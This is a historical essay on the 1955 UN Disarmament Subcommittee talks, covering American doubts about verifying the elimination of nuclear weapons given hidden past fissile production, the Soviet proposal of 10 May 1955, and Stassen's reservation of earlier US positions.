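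In April 1950 the US National Security Council's strategy paper NSC 68 had set a much higher danger point, a Soviet stock of about 200 bombs, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a course on nuclear strategy. At 5 kilograms per bomb, a 5 percent error could hide enough material for 200 bombs only once a state had made 20 tonnes, and a 10 percent error only once it had made 10. By this standard the Soviet Union was still some way from the danger point in 1955, though both it and the United States were building plants that would take them past it.

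Hydrogen bombs, which nobody had yet tested when the panel met that June, weakened the case for tolerating a few hidden weapons. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, so a hidden stock of plutonium could supply the triggers for much larger weapons. The American test at Bikini in March 1954 released about 15 megatons, roughly 700 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb. A dozen hidden bombs of that size could destroy a dozen of the largest cities and much of the surrounding area.

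A state needed other ingredients and a working design to turn hidden plutonium into hydrogen bombs, but both countries had exploded thermonuclear devices by the end of 1953. Inspectors counting fissile material therefore had to assume that each missing kilogram might end up in a hydrogen bomb rather than a less destructive fission bomb.

### Warnings inside the American government, 1950 to 1953

American officials had known about the problem for almost five years when they raised it in the Subcommittee. The earliest known official statements of it date from 1950, when the congressional staff study also described it. That April, Acheson asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American bomb plants, whether the UN majority plan still made technical sense.

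The AEC answered on 26 June, after consulting its scientific advisory committee. Pike, its acting chairman, reported no scientific discovery that changed the situation (*The Acting Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*). But he listed the "great accumulation" of uranium-235 and plutonium, "at least in this country", among the changes that had undermined the plan's assumptions. He wrote that this accumulation and the new Soviet bomb clearly created "serious problems" for putting the controls into operation, but he did not explain what the problems were.

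That summer, Acheson wrote to Gordon Dean, the AEC's new head, asking how anyone could be sure that states had handed over all their accumulated stocks. Without adequate assurance, he wrote in the State Department letter, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman*, perhaps no control plan, "the United Nations or any other", could prevent atomic weapons from appearing without warning. He asked which scientific methods could settle the question and how certain the answer would be. He also told Dean that the government would continue to support the UN plan at the General Assembly's autumn session.

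By March 1952 the AEC was more explicit. In comments on a draft of the American disclosure plan, it warned that the growth of both countries' stocks made it "increasingly difficult" to confirm a declaration "by purely technical methods" (Atomic Energy Commission, 1952). It nevertheless maintained that this did not affect the adequacy of the UN plan. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the AEC thought that other evidence, such as intelligence or information from defectors, would confirm what technical methods could not.

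The AEC also proposed splitting the last stage of disclosure in two, so that states would reveal the past output of their weapon plants before revealing how many weapons they had. Inspectors could then have compared the two figures. But the AEC strongly urged governments to agree on a complete control plan before any of the later stages began, which would have delayed the opening of the production records.

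The experts who spoke to the Oppenheimer Panel that June expected little difficulty with inspection once it had begun. Two of them thought that a few hundred observers could detect any major secret programme in the Soviet Union if they could visit all acknowledged arms plants at any time, go anywhere else after showing cause, and question supervisors. But their estimate assumed a much more extensive examination of Soviet industry at the start, and inspectors would have to find the old stocks during that examination.

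Three weeks after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, returned to the problem of hidden material in *Atomic Control Plan*. Bowie (1953) wrote that international control of existing stockpiles would be the best protection, but that it was difficult to know whether states had secretly kept some back. He suggested converting the surrendered material into forms that would take a long time to turn back into weapons, and storing it somewhere remote. Both measures would make the declared stock safer but would not address material that a state had never declared.

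### The meeting of 4 January 1955

Officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the AEC voiced these judgements at a meeting in Washington on 4 January 1955. They had met to review NSC 112, the 1951 paper that set out the principles of American disarmament policy. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), which one of its officials drafted three days later, summarizes what each man said.

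Major General Herbert Loper, speaking for the Defense Department, made the strongest claim, that neither the UN plan nor any other could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons because of "the impossibility of accounting fully for past production of fissionable materials". He concluded that continuing to say Washington wanted to eliminate them would endanger the United States and its allies. His department had wider objections to disarmament, so the technical argument suited a position it already held.

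Loper also mentioned a suggestion that the United States support a plan to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. He thought a strengthened version of the UN plan would probably be adequate for this. A plan for reductions could have tolerated some error in the accounts, because a few hidden bombs matter much less between countries that openly keep many.

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, said that his agency had looked at the question technically and reached a similar view. He thought complete disarmament was impossible because "one could never assure that nuclear armaments had actually been ...". Yet the AEC plan he then read out required states to disclose their armaments, and inspectors to verify that the disclosures were accurate and complete, before the United States cut anything. If past production could not be fully accounted for, inspectors could not verify completeness, and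 under a strict reading the American cuts would never begin.

Bowie called effective inspection the heart of the matter and said it was getting harder as inventories of nuclear material grew. He wondered whether the two sides might start with something smaller, and suggested studying how inspectors could verify a halt in fissile material production. A halt would have stopped P, the total production in the error formula, from growing, though it would not have revealed any old stock.

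Nobody at the meeting challenged the technical premise. Bowie wanted to explore disarmament and Loper did not, but both accepted that old stocks were a serious obstacle. The memorandum records no estimate of the error, no production figures and no limit on how many hidden bombs the United States could tolerate. Loper and Strauss treated the uncertainty as decisive without discussing how large it was.

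### What the Americans told the Subcommittee in March 1955

In March 1955 the American delegation told the other four governments in the Subcommittee that the difficulty of "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials" raised doubt that "presently foreseeable plans can completely guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons".

This was milder than what Loper and Strauss had said in private. "Presently foreseeable" left open that someone might find a better method, and the delegation doubted only that elimination could be completely guaranteed, so inspectors might still verify large reductions. The delegation did not say how much material might go missing, or that the United States had given up the goal of elimination. On 8 March it had joined Britain, France and Canada in proposing how to phase a disarmament programme, and the four governments were still arguing with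 the Soviet Union about the timetable.

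## The London talks and the Soviet proposal of 10 May 1955

The American warning came early in a session that had started badly. The Subcommittee reconvened at Lancaster House in London on 25 February 1955. The newsreel *News in Brief* (British Movietone News, 1955) shows Anthony Nutting, the British minister who welcomed the delegates, with Henry Cabot Lodge of the United States, Norman Robertson of Canada, Jules Moch of France and Andrei Gromyko of the Soviet Union. They met in private, but understood that the verbatim record would eventually become public.

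A week earlier the Soviet news agency TASS had carried a proposal to destroy all nuclear stocks immediately, freeze conventional forces and military budgets at their level of 1 January 1955, and call a world disarmament conference. Gromyko insisted on discussing this proposal first. Nutting complained to Parliament on 28 March that it had taken up most of the first three weeks, although it did not even ban the production of new weapons (Hansard, 1955). The Western delegations offered to accept it as part of a complete programme with a production ban and effective control. The Soviet delegate refused and wanted the stocks destroyed before the delegations examined the rest of the programme. Each government could then have destroyed only the stocks it chose to declare, because no inspectors would have looked for any others, and its factories could have kept making more.

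Soviet policy soon shifted again. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), a study for the American government's disarmament agency, calls these months a period of "oscillation". On 11 March Moscow appeared to return to the Anglo-French plan of 1954, and on 18 March it submitted a detailed version of its own. Both sides now wanted to start with a freeze, make the conventional cuts in two stages and turn nuclear stocks over to peaceful uses. They also nearly agreed on when to stop making nuclear weapons. The West proposed stopping at the end of the first stage, and the Soviet Union at the beginning of the second.

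According to Clemens and Griffiths, nobody in the Subcommittee mentioned ending the production of fissile material. A ban on making weapons would have closed the assembly plants but let reactors and enrichment plants keep running, perhaps for civil purposes. Their output would have added to the total amount of fissile material that inspectors would later have to reconstruct.

### Force ceilings and the 75 per cent compromise

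The Western delegations proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and China each keep between 1 and 1.5 million troops, and Britain and France 650,000 each. The Soviet delegation wanted all five to cut their forces by a third instead, a demand it had been making since 1948.

Cutting every country's forces by the same percentage preserves any imbalance between them. If one country has 4.5 million troops and another has 3 million, cutting both by a third leaves 3 million and 2 million, the same ratio as before. A speaker in a later United Nations debate said that the one-third cut, combined with an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, would have given the Soviet Union "a perpetual advantage". A percentage cut is also harder to check than a ceiling, because inspectors need to know how many troops there were at the start as well as how many remain. When the Western delegates asked how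 the cut would affect Soviet forces, the Soviet delegate said that his government would tell them after everyone had signed the treaty.

By late March the talks were no longer private. Gromyko gave TASS an interview on 24 March, Moch answered him publicly the next day, and Nutting gave Parliament the British version on 28 March. But the delegates kept negotiating, and in April the Western side submitted three more papers. One, on the aims of nuclear disarmament, also covered the conversion of nuclear energy to peaceful uses. The other two dealt with the main disputes, over timing and control.

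On 19 April, Britain and France put forward the memorandum on timing. Their 1954 plan had delayed the elimination of nuclear weapons until all the conventional cuts were complete, while the Soviet plan of 18 March placed it at the beginning of the second stage, when half the cuts would be complete. The new memorandum proposed a compromise in which prohibition and elimination would begin after states had made 75 per cent of the agreed cuts.

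A country reducing its forces from 4 million to 1.5 million would cut 2.5 million troops. Under the Soviet timetable, it would have started eliminating nuclear weapons after cutting the first 1.25 million, compared with 1.875 million under the Anglo-French compromise and all 2.5 million under the original Western plan. The timing mattered to Western governments because they relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army.

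Nutting told Parliament that the offer depended on agreement to drastic cuts by the five powers and to "a really effective system of international control". It had only two sponsors, as the United States and Canada withheld their approval until they had seen the Soviet response, a detail that Soviet historians later emphasized. Moscow therefore had to respond to the compromise before Washington had endorsed it.

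In a paper dated 21 April, all four Western governments proposed a single control organ whose powers would expand as the programme moved from conventional to nuclear disarmament. Each stage would begin only after the organ was in position and had reported that it was ready. The Soviet plan of March called for a temporary organ for conventional cuts and a permanent one for nuclear weapons. Its stages would follow a fixed schedule of 6 to 12 months each, with inspectors taking up their positions as each began. Western delegates complained that the Soviet process was automatic, and Soviet writers replied that the Western version preserved parts of the Baruch Plan.

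Both sides promised inspectors "unrestricted access", but the terms differed. The Western paper gave them access to installations and facilities "as required by them" to perform their duties, so the inspectors would decide where they needed to go. The Soviet text limited them to establishments "subject to control", which the governments would specify. Under the Soviet terms, inspectors could have thoroughly checked every declared plant on an agreed list, but they would have had no right to open an undeclared vault.

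For several weeks the Soviet delegate criticized the Western papers, saying that they did not advance the Subcommittee's work or meet his government's objections to the timing and to the inspectors' powers. On 10 May he tabled a new proposal that adopted much of what he had been rejecting.

### The proposal part by part

The Soviet government published the text the same evening, and a 12-page New York pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), later reprinted it in full. The proposal began with a political declaration, which Moscow wanted the UN to adopt to end the cold war. The declaration called for the four occupying powers to withdraw from Germany, for bases on foreign soil to be dismantled, for disputes in the Far East to be settled and for propaganda for a new war to end. West Germany had joined NATO only days earlier, so the demand for withdrawal concerned one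 of the most contentious issues of the time. The declaration said that settling these matters would "create the requisite conditions" for a broad disarmament programme.

In its disarmament programme, the Soviet Union adopted the Western troop ceilings for all five powers, with corresponding limits on conventional arms and military budgets. It also accepted 1954 as the base year for the initial freeze. A world conference in early 1956 would set the ceilings for smaller countries. China's ceiling needed the consent of its government, which had no seat in the Subcommittee. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, sent that July, reports the Soviet view that China would have to take part in any decision about its own forces.

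The cuts would take two years, with one stage in 1956 and the other in 1957. The nuclear prohibition would take effect once 75 per cent of the conventional reductions were complete, as Britain and France had suggested. If states had made half the cuts in each year at a steady pace, they would have reached that point in the middle of 1957. This would have left about six months to eliminate every nuclear weapon and check that none remained.

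States would also stop testing nuclear weapons during the first stage. India had already suggested a test ban, but Clemens and Griffiths identify the Soviet proposal as the first by a great power. An international commission would supervise the ban and report to the General Assembly. Like the ban the Oppenheimer Panel had favoured in 1952, the Soviet ban did not depend on any account of fissile material. The Soviet government later decided that a test ban needed no special inspection at all.

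The proposal would have closed all military bases on foreign territory in 1956 and 1957. This would have weakened the United States far more than the Soviet Union, because American strategy depended on air bases in Europe, North Africa and Asia. The proposal also included the single control organ that the Western powers wanted, but it left any action against violators to the Security Council, where each great power had a veto. In 1946 Baruch had tried to remove the veto in such cases.

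The table compares the 10 May proposal with the Western position that spring.

| Issue | Western position, March and April | Soviet proposal, 10 May | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troop ceilings | 1 to 1.5 million for the US, USSR and China; 650,000 for Britain and France | The same | Accepted |
| Base year for the freeze | 1954 | 1954 | Accepted |
| Start of nuclear elimination | After all conventional cuts; Britain and France offered 75 per cent | After 75 per cent | Anglo-French offer accepted |
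| Control organ | One, with expanding powers | One, with expanding powers | Accepted |
| Inspectors in place | Before each stage begins | As each stage begins | Disputed |
| Move to the next stage | When the control organ reports that it is ready | By calendar, one year per stage | Disputed |
| Inspectors' access | Wherever their duties require | Specified sites subject to control | Disputed |
| Nuclear tests | No separate ban | Ban in the first stage | Soviet addition |
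| Foreign bases | No provision | All closed by the end of 1957 | Soviet addition |
| Warning of attack | No provision | Control posts in the first stage | Soviet addition |

The Soviet Union had made real concessions on the size of armies and the order of disarmament. The three rows marked as disputed all concern inspection, and each dispute affected whether inspectors could search for fissile material produced in the past. To reconstruct past production, inspectors would have needed time before elimination began, the power to stop the programme if the accounts did not add up, and access to undeclared sites.

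### What the control section conceded

In a separate section on control, the Soviet government argued that governments distrusted each other too much to let foreign inspectors into the factories on which their security depended. It added that even an agreement promising such inspection would "create a false sense of security", because there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading inspection and for "organizing the clandestine manufacture of atomic and hydrogen weapons". Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, made the same point the next day at the conference that founded the Warsaw Pact. "It is possible to have controllers," he said, "but not to exert control."

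The passage on evasion describes secret production after controls begin, since a state can evade a control system only once the system exists. It does not mention fissile material left over from earlier years, which the American delegation had warned about in March. Clemens and Griffiths nevertheless read the Soviet proposal as acknowledging that "hidden nuclear stockpiles" were an undeniable possibility. This reading is reasonable, because secretly made weapons would accumulate into a secret stock, but "stockpiles" is their word for what the passage calls "clandestine manufacture".

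How close the Soviet admission came to the American one depends on what "manufacture" covers. If it means making plutonium or enriched uranium in a secret plant, the Soviet statement was probably too pessimistic. Inspectors had a fair chance of finding such a plant, but only with the access that the Soviet Union was still refusing.

But a state that had secretly kept some fissile material could also make weapons from it without running a reactor or an enrichment plant. In this case, the Soviet and American warnings describe the same danger. The Soviet passage does not distinguish between the two routes, and it gives no estimate of how many weapons a state could make by either.

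Both governments said that international control could not guarantee the absence of nuclear weapons, but only the American delegation explicitly traced this to past production. The two statements therefore do not show that the governments agreed on the cause.

The admission that even inspection might fail still changed the Soviet position considerably. Moscow could hardly go on demanding a simple ban without inspection, and Clemens and Griffiths conclude that the admission effectively ended that demand. The pamphlet's cover title nevertheless referred to "Strict international control and inspection".

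Clemens and Griffiths also point to a contradiction in the proposal, in which Moscow conceded that inspectors might miss secret weapons yet called for eliminating every nuclear weapon within about two and a half years. When Bulganin presented a revised version at the Geneva summit in July, he left out the passage on clandestine weapons and the political declaration. But Moscow did not disown the original, and in September it asked the United Nations to circulate both versions to the General Assembly.

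### Confidence first, and posts to watch for an attack

The Soviet Union proposed to resolve the contradiction by building confidence before relying on inspection. Settling the political disputes would reduce distrust, and governments might then open their factories to inspectors. Moscow never said that they would, and Clemens and Griffiths think Soviet leaders more likely expected unrestricted inspection to become unnecessary as relations improved.

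This follows more easily from the argument about distrust than from the argument about evasion. Better relations may persuade unwilling governments to admit inspectors, but they will not improve the inspectors' instruments or repair old production records if hidden weapons cannot be found even with permission to look. Confidence could still help by making governments more willing to live with the remaining doubt. They would then be accepting disarmament because they trusted the other side, which is roughly what Western governments had refused to do since 1946.

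The proposal also left unclear whether disarmament had to wait for the political settlements. In July the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told his allies that the proposal was an advance but "hedged around with political conditions", which might let Moscow put off its part of the programme indefinitely, according to NATO's *Summary Reports of the North Atlantic Council* (1955). A Western delegate quoted by the United Nations (1956) also read the text as making political settlements a condition of large-scale disarmament, and complained that Gromyko had since withdrawn from that position. The wording alone does not show whether the offer was sincere.

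The more practical part of the Soviet answer was for states to admit international control posts during the first stage "at large ports, at railway junctions, on main motor highways, and in aerodromes". The observers would watch for preparations for a surprise attack and would not have to find bombs or audit production records.

A plutonium core fits in a small container, but an invasion needs troops, tanks, fuel and ammunition, most of which have to travel by road, rail or sea. Observers at a few hundred junctions might notice an unusual build-up even if they knew nothing about the attacker's nuclear stock. The observation posts would also have put foreigners inside the Soviet Union at the start of the programme, a notable offer from such a closed country.

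The posts' value against a nuclear attack was less certain. Bombers at their bases could take off without unusual traffic on the roads, so a post could give warning only if it was at the right airfield and could report quickly. An attacker would know where the posts were and could route its forces around them. At Geneva the Western leaders dismissed fixed posts as insufficient on their own, while Soviet speakers continued to defend them. In materials published by the U.S.S.R. Supreme Soviet (1956), the deputy B. G. Gafurov calls them "reliable guarantees against sudden attack".

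With this proposal the Soviet government began to separate the aim of reducing the danger of war from that of disarmament, which earlier plans had combined. The posts and the test ban could serve the first aim without anyone knowing how much fissile material existed. In May 1955 Moscow still presented them as parts of comprehensive disarmament, but in March 1956 it began to pursue partial measures openly.

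### Western reactions and the recess

Moch responded the same day. He called the Soviet move historic because it repeated earlier Western proposals, and added that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". James Wadsworth of the United States said at the next meeting, on 12 May, that he was "gratified" the Soviet Union had largely accepted ideas the West had long been putting forward. Nutting called the proposal "an encouraging development and a significant advance", and the Canadian delegate, Johnson, welcomed "a marked advance".

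None of the delegates who praised the Soviet proposal had accepted it. They mostly welcomed the Western ideas it contained, and they had had two days at most to study the rest. On 13 June Nutting told Parliament that it was still not clear whether the control organ would have enough power to guarantee that every state disarmed. When Clement Davies, a Liberal member, asked whether the government still insisted on an effective control organ, Nutting replied that this was "the nub of the whole question", according to Hansard.

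On 10 May, the day Moscow put forward its proposal, the Western governments invited the Soviet leaders to a summit. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may have meant the proposal to improve the atmosphere before the leaders met. The Western delegations argued for a recess, apparently because the summit might change the terms of the talks. The Soviet delegation protested that the Subcommittee should carry on and prepare an agreement for the leaders to consider. The Western majority prevailed, and the session ended on 18 May.

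Arkady Sobolev, a Soviet delegate in New York, later suggested reconvening on 6 June for a substantive debate on the Soviet proposal, but the Subcommittee declined. On 6 July Nutting told Parliament that the Western governments were still studying the proposal in detail (Hansard, 1955). The Subcommittee did not hold another working session until 29 August, when the American delegation arrived with different priorities.

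## The United States drops elimination and reserves its earlier positions, May to September 1955

Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota who had been running the American foreign aid programme, set those priorities. He became Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament on 19 March 1955 and within ten weeks advised the government to stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. More than three months later, the United States told the Subcommittee that its earlier positions were no longer firm offers.

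### A full-time official for disarmament

The post grew out of a disagreement between the State and Defense Departments. In early 1955 State wanted to examine limited first steps, such as halting the production of nuclear fuel, or cutting nuclear weapons without waiting for conventional cuts. Defense wanted a comprehensive plan for all armaments. Under its proposal, the major powers would have to agree on the whole plan first, and an international body would own all atomic material. Defense put this in writing three weeks after its own General Loper had said that no plan could guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons.

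The National Security Council, where the president met his senior defence and foreign policy advisers, discussed the dispute on 10 February. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that Eisenhower had five questions in front of him and cared most about the first, which was whether one person should spend at least a year on disarmament. He wanted "some one exceptional brain" to work on nothing else. John Foster Dulles credited Lewis Strauss of the AEC with the idea, but a State Department official's notes credit Robert Bowie, who had already suggested it in January.

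Five weeks before Stassen started work, Eisenhower also told the Council that he had changed his mind about abolition. He said he would previously have accepted a foolproof system for abolishing nuclear weapons even without any cut in conventional forces. He no longer believed that anyone could devise such a system, so he had returned to the established American position of linking nuclear abolition to conventional cuts. Dulles replied that taking no steps at all while waiting for an absolutely foolproof system also carried very grave risks.

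The Council agreed on interim instructions for the London talks. American delegates would keep supporting the current positions, including the UN majority plan, but with "adjustments in emphasis to take account of presently-accumulated stockpiles", and would avoid anything that might interfere with later proposals. The delegation's March warning about past production fits these instructions. The United States was therefore already keeping itself free to change course when it joined its allies in submitting detailed disarmament papers in March and April. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, expected the London meeting to be largely a cold war exercise.

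Stassen held his post until 15 February 1958, according to the Eisenhower Library. The Council had recommended that he have full access to the departments' information and views, an adviser each from the State Department, the Defense Department, the AEC and the CIA, and a panel of at least three consultants from outside government. Dulles wanted him to stay close to the departments and warned against thinking about disarmament in an ivory tower. Stassen could not impose the policies he wrote. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the published documents says he spent much of his time trying to settle differences between agencies and Eisenhower made the major decisions.

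### The report of 26 May

Stassen presented his first report to the Council on 26 May, sixteen days after the Soviet Union had accepted the Anglo-French timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he began his summary by advising that American policy "should no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons" as part of an arms control system.

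Eisenhower said he substantially agreed. As he understood the report, there was little chance of removing the nuclear danger through an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons or ban their use. The minutes do not record anyone defending elimination as a goal or asking how much hidden material inspectors might miss.

Stassen proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union level off their arms instead. They would keep their nuclear weapons but stop improving the aircraft, missiles and other means of delivering them. He argued that this would be the main limit on how much more damage each side could do to the other. Inspectors from both countries would then watch for preparations for a surprise attack.

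Each government would report its flights, troop movements and submarine activity in advance, and inspectors would compare these reports with what they saw. Stassen said that a large unreported movement would be a very good sign of hostile intent. Inspectors could make these comparisons without the old records that an audit of past production required, and without knowing how many bombs either side had.

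Stassen's reply to Vice President Richard Nixon shows how much this relaxed the demands on inspectors. Nixon pointed out that the plan would eventually have to cover all the communist countries, including China, which the United States did not recognize. Stassen thought an agreement between the two main powers would be enough for the first five or possibly ten years. The United States would still have its "great nuclear capability" in that period, he reasoned, so it need not worry much if the Soviets were to "smuggle a few bombs" to China.

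By giving up elimination, Stassen made the past-production problem tolerable without solving it, since a few hidden bombs would matter much less if both sides still had stockpiles. The drawback was that those stockpiles would remain, and his summary on 26 May did not mention reducing them.

Other parts of the plan also departed from earlier American proposals. The United States and the Soviet Union would sit on the inspection commissions themselves, instead of leaving the work to neutral countries as in Korea. Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought a year and a half of inspections there had shown what to expect of Soviet intentions. The plan also dealt with the future level of German and Japanese arms.

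Eisenhower mainly criticized the report for paying too little attention to controlling delivery systems such as planes, submarines and intercontinental missiles. He wanted an international commission to have the right to inspect them and to put radar stations anywhere in any country. Stassen replied that his system already implied such provisions.

The president also worried about leaks. He said that if the Soviets learned what Washington was considering, they would treat those ideas as a minimum and press for further concessions. So the discussion stayed secret. In June and July, while Anthony Nutting was telling the British Parliament that the Western governments were still studying the Soviet proposal, American officials were deciding whether they still wanted the proposal's main goal.

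### The departments respond

The Council did not adopt the report on 26 May. It asked the departments to study the recommendations and asked Stassen to report by 1 July on where they agreed and disagreed. Stassen hoped to win over the government's "top two hundred policy-makers" in about four weeks, so that a proposal would be ready if the leaders of the great powers met that summer. Dulles praised the presentation but said the matter was not simple and raised many problems.

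Stassen and his staff visited the agencies during the first three weeks of June. On 3 June they met Allen Dulles and five other CIA officials, then John Foster Dulles and six others from the State Department. They saw the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other Defense officials on 6 June, the AEC on 15 June, and more State Department staff on 21 June.

The agencies had started the year far apart. The State Department's interest that winter in limited first steps was closest to Stassen's plan. The Defense Department's paper put agreement on a complete plan first, which was harder to reconcile with Stassen's self-contained first phase. Strauss had described the AEC's plan as a middle ground between the two departments, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955). But the AEC plan began with verified disclosure,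 whereas Stassen wanted to start with inspection against surprise attack.

The argument continued until the day before the next Council meeting. The Office of the Historian's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy* lists two memoranda from the Joint Chiefs to Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, and one from Wilson to the president. An aide told Eisenhower what Wilson had written on 29 June. That day Dulles sent his own draft to five colleagues, asking for comments before a 3 p.m. meeting. The Council also had a fourth volume from Stassen, which its staff had circulated on 23 June.

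On 30 June the Council decided that the United States should "actively seek" an international system to limit and cut armed forces and weapons. Two years later James Lay, the Council's executive secretary, circulated a paper that still quoted the decision as basic policy (Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). The quoted sentence doesn't mention eliminating nuclear weapons or Stassen's levelling-off. Departments that wanted deep cuts and those that expected no agreement could both accept it.

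Washington therefore had a broad formula for the Geneva summit in July, where Eisenhower proposed Open Skies. It had not told other governments whether elimination was still its goal, and the Subcommittee was due to meet again on 29 August.

### "Reserved and inactive"

On 5 August Stassen, who had also become deputy American representative on the Disarmament Commission, sent Dulles and Lodge identical letters about the coming session, proposing an "inactive status" for earlier American positions. Lodge replied in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)* that this seemed satisfactory, but that he was not sure he knew all of them. He also asked what would happen to the British, French and Canadian positions, and warned that trying to get those governments' agreement before 29 August could cause serious delay.

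Lodge mostly wanted to keep attention on Open Skies. He complained that the British and French had tended to take Soviet schemes at face value, and he did not want to give them a chance to "wriggle away" from the president's plan. Making the old positions inactive would help by giving the other delegations less to discuss.

The Soviet government learned of the change in the US position before the Subcommittee did. On 25 August Stassen met two Soviet diplomats, Sergei Striganov and Aleksandr Zinchuk, at the State Department. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955), he told them that the United States would treat its previous positions in the United Nations and the Subcommittee as "reserved and inactive", neither withdrawing nor reaffirming them.

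Stassen's reasons were that the United States needed to study further what inspection could achieve and that the technological situation was changing. He did not mention fissile material or past production. A listener who knew about the American warning in March could have guessed what he meant by technology, but Stassen did not say that the United States had stopped believing in verified elimination.

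The Soviet diplomats seem to have been more interested in Stassen's remark that the United States might propose panels of experts to test inspection methods at selected sites in each country. They asked two or three times how the panels would work and who would sit on them. The memorandum records no question about the reservation, though it would have been natural for them to report to Moscow before discussing it.

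According to TIME's *The First Testing*, the Subcommittee met four days later in a small basement room at UN headquarters, where Stassen joined Lodge for the United States, Paul Martin represented Canada, and Arkady Sobolev represented the Soviet Union. Eisenhower said on the opening day, in his *Statement by the President Concerning New York Meeting* (1955), that he was sure the talks could "produce practical results" if they kept to the spirit of Geneva. Historians usually date the formal reservation to 6 September, about a week into the session.

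### What the reservation changed

In treaty law, a state makes a reservation to exempt itself from part of a treaty or to change how that part applies to it. The Subcommittee had no treaty, so the word had a looser meaning there. A delegation that reserved its position told the others not to rely on its earlier statements, without saying what its new position would be.

The reservation mattered because the Soviet Union had just accepted several Western proposals, including the troop ceilings. If a Soviet delegate now said that his government accepted the American figures and asked to move on to the next item, an American delegate could answer that the figures were under review. Other governments could no longer accept the American offer, although the United States had not withdrawn it or broken a promise.

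Both alternatives to reserving its earlier positions were unattractive to Washington. If it withdrew them, it would have to announce that it no longer proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons, less than a year after the General Assembly had unanimously called for their prohibition. If it reaffirmed its positions, it would commit itself to a programme whose last stage the president thought nobody could check.

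Lodge later listed the main subjects the reservation covered: conventional cuts, a ban on nuclear weapons, smaller nuclear stockpiles, and the order in which these steps would happen. Together they made up nearly all of the comprehensive disarmament the Subcommittee had been discussing.

The technical problem was much narrower than that. Hidden plutonium could defeat a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons, but it did not directly affect whether inspectors could count soldiers. Even nuclear reductions could have gone ahead despite some error in the accounts, as Loper himself had suggested in January.

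The Americans had an argument for reserving the troop ceilings as well. At the United Nations in December, Lodge said that governments would have to set the final figures in light of what they could do about nuclear weapons and inspection (United Nations' *First Committee, 810th Meeting* (1955)). The Western powers had offered the ceilings as part of a programme that ended with the elimination of nuclear weapons. If elimination was impossible, it was reasonable to reconsider the rest of the programme.

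But a second look did not obviously call for larger armies. If Western governments kept the nuclear weapons that offset the bigger Soviet army, they could presumably manage with fewer soldiers, as long as the Soviet Union accepted the same ceiling and inspectors could check it. Lodge's argument is stronger on inspection, because the two sides still disagreed about where inspectors could go.

### How other governments took it

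The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, put the Soviet case to the General Assembly on 23 September, in a speech printed in the United Nations' *520th Plenary Meeting* (1955). He listed the Western ideas his government had accepted in May and said it expected a response on nuclear weapons. He argued that common troop ceilings removed the Western excuse for keeping atomic weapons, because the West would no longer have any "inferiority" in conventional forces to make up for.

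Molotov also objected to Dulles's remark the day before that the limitation of armaments "becomes virtually unattainable". In the United Nations text of Molotov's speech, he complains that this cast doubt on the usefulness of the Disarmament Commission. He added that the Soviet Union was cutting 640,000 men from its forces by 15 December and invited other powers to do the same without waiting for a treaty.

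Britain and France were in an awkward position because they had written the 75 per cent compromise that Moscow accepted, and now their main ally had put its own disarmament positions on hold. They did not break with Washington, and that autumn they and Canada co-sponsored a resolution giving priority to Open Skies. Lodge reported that they became enthusiastic because Eisenhower agreed to link his plan to some limited disarmament. The link also helped to answer the Soviet charge that the United States was interested only in inspection.

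Other delegations noticed Canada's doubts. Krishna Menon of India told the General Assembly on 16 December that the first Western draft had caused "grave apprehensions", some of which had appeared in the Canadian representative's own remarks. Menon called that draft a "stalling" resolution that began to abandon principles the Assembly had accepted, according to the United Nations' *559th Plenary Meeting* (1955). He thought later amendments had rescued some of those principles. The Polish delegate complained of control without disarmament, and the Czechoslovak delegate said the West was giving up on a comprehensive programme.

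The Yugoslav delegate, Mates, was more sympathetic. On 8 December he said that the staged plan had made real progress in the first half of the year, until a "new approach" overtook it, one based on the difficulty of checking that nuclear weapons had been eliminated (United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Eight Hundred and Seventh Meeting* (1955)). He accepted that the difficulty was formidable but thought that political considerations had also played a large part. He was encouraged that none of the speakers who stressed the difficulty had concluded that comprehensive disarmament was impossible.

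Four days later Lodge came close to that conclusion. He said that nobody could fully account for nuclear material by any known scientific means, so total elimination was "scientifically impossible at present". A comprehensive plan could include elimination once governments could control it effectively, "but not before". Lodge was much more direct than Stassen had been with the Soviet diplomats in August, and he made clear that the United States would keep elimination out of any treaty until someone found a new technical method and governments agreed on adequate inspection.

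### Lodge asks for the reservation to go

Lodge defended the reservation in public but disliked it. The General Assembly passed the Western resolution on 16 December by 56 votes to 7, and later that month he asked Stassen for a change of policy. In another *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, he wrote that Stassen should have authority to lift the reservation, particularly on conventional cuts, nuclear weapons and the staging of disarmament. He understood why the government had made it, but thought the United States could get the same results without a device "so clumsy from a parliamentary viewpoint" and so damaging in the cold war.

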